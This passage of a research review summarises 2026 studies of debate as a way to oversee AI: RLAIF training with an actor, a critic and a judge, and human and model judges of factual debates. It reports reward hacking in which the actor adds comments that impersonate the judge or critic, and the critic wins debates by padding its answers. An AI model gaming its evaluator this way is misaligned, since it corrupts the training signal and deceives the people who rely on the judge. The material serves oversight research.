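Training puts far more pressure on a judge than choosing among ten answers does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model learned to be both actor and critic. The judge gave eight verdicts on each answer, and if six favoured the actor, the actor received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a summary with the same title, explain that users would receive only the actor's first answer. The critic's purpose is to make the training signal more accurate.

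Without a critic, the actor's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept rising. The actor had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its answers did this by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the actor's answers, so slower training may partly explain why the actor took longer to exploit the judge.

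The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Rebuttals helped only when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words.

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the actor was no better than no critic, although an ordinary prompted critic had been enough in the best-of-n tests. Best-of-n can only select from what the models already write, but an actor in training can develop new ways to fool the judge, and the critic then has to learn to expose them.

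### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims, one true and one false. In one debate, for example, one copy argued that US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the other argued that it had only supported exploratory research. Each judge chose a claim before reading the debate and again afterward.

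| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant, so the paper's title is too general about models. People improved most, but they still finished far below the five large models, which probably knew many of the facts from training.

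The human result also comes from a small group. The whole study had 507 participants, but the percentages for this condition fit 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. People who heard a consultant instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final scores of the two groups differ by only nine points, which could be due to chance. The debate group also began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain could have come from answering a second time.

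To test whether models could abandon a false belief, Carro and colleagues told some of them to hold one. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under this instruction from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers told these models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

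These results are compatible with the gains on code and puzzles because the judges had different tasks. A judge can test a program on a new input or check a puzzle answer against the examples, but it usually can't verify a claim about aviation policy from the debate alone. It then has to rely on its memory or on which side sounds more credible. People who know little about the subject can learn facts from the debaters, but a persuasive false argument does more harm to a model that already knows the answer, because the model may abandon a correct answer.

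The critics' instructions also differed. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with an answer, so an objection was evidence of an error. In the factual debates, one side always had to defend the false claim, so the judge could learn nothing from the mere fact that the debaters disagreed. The debaters in both studies had neither an answer key nor a hidden source text to quote. Model judges have benefited from debate in earlier experiments where the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. A fair comparison of people and models would need both to judge the same debates about facts that neither already knew.
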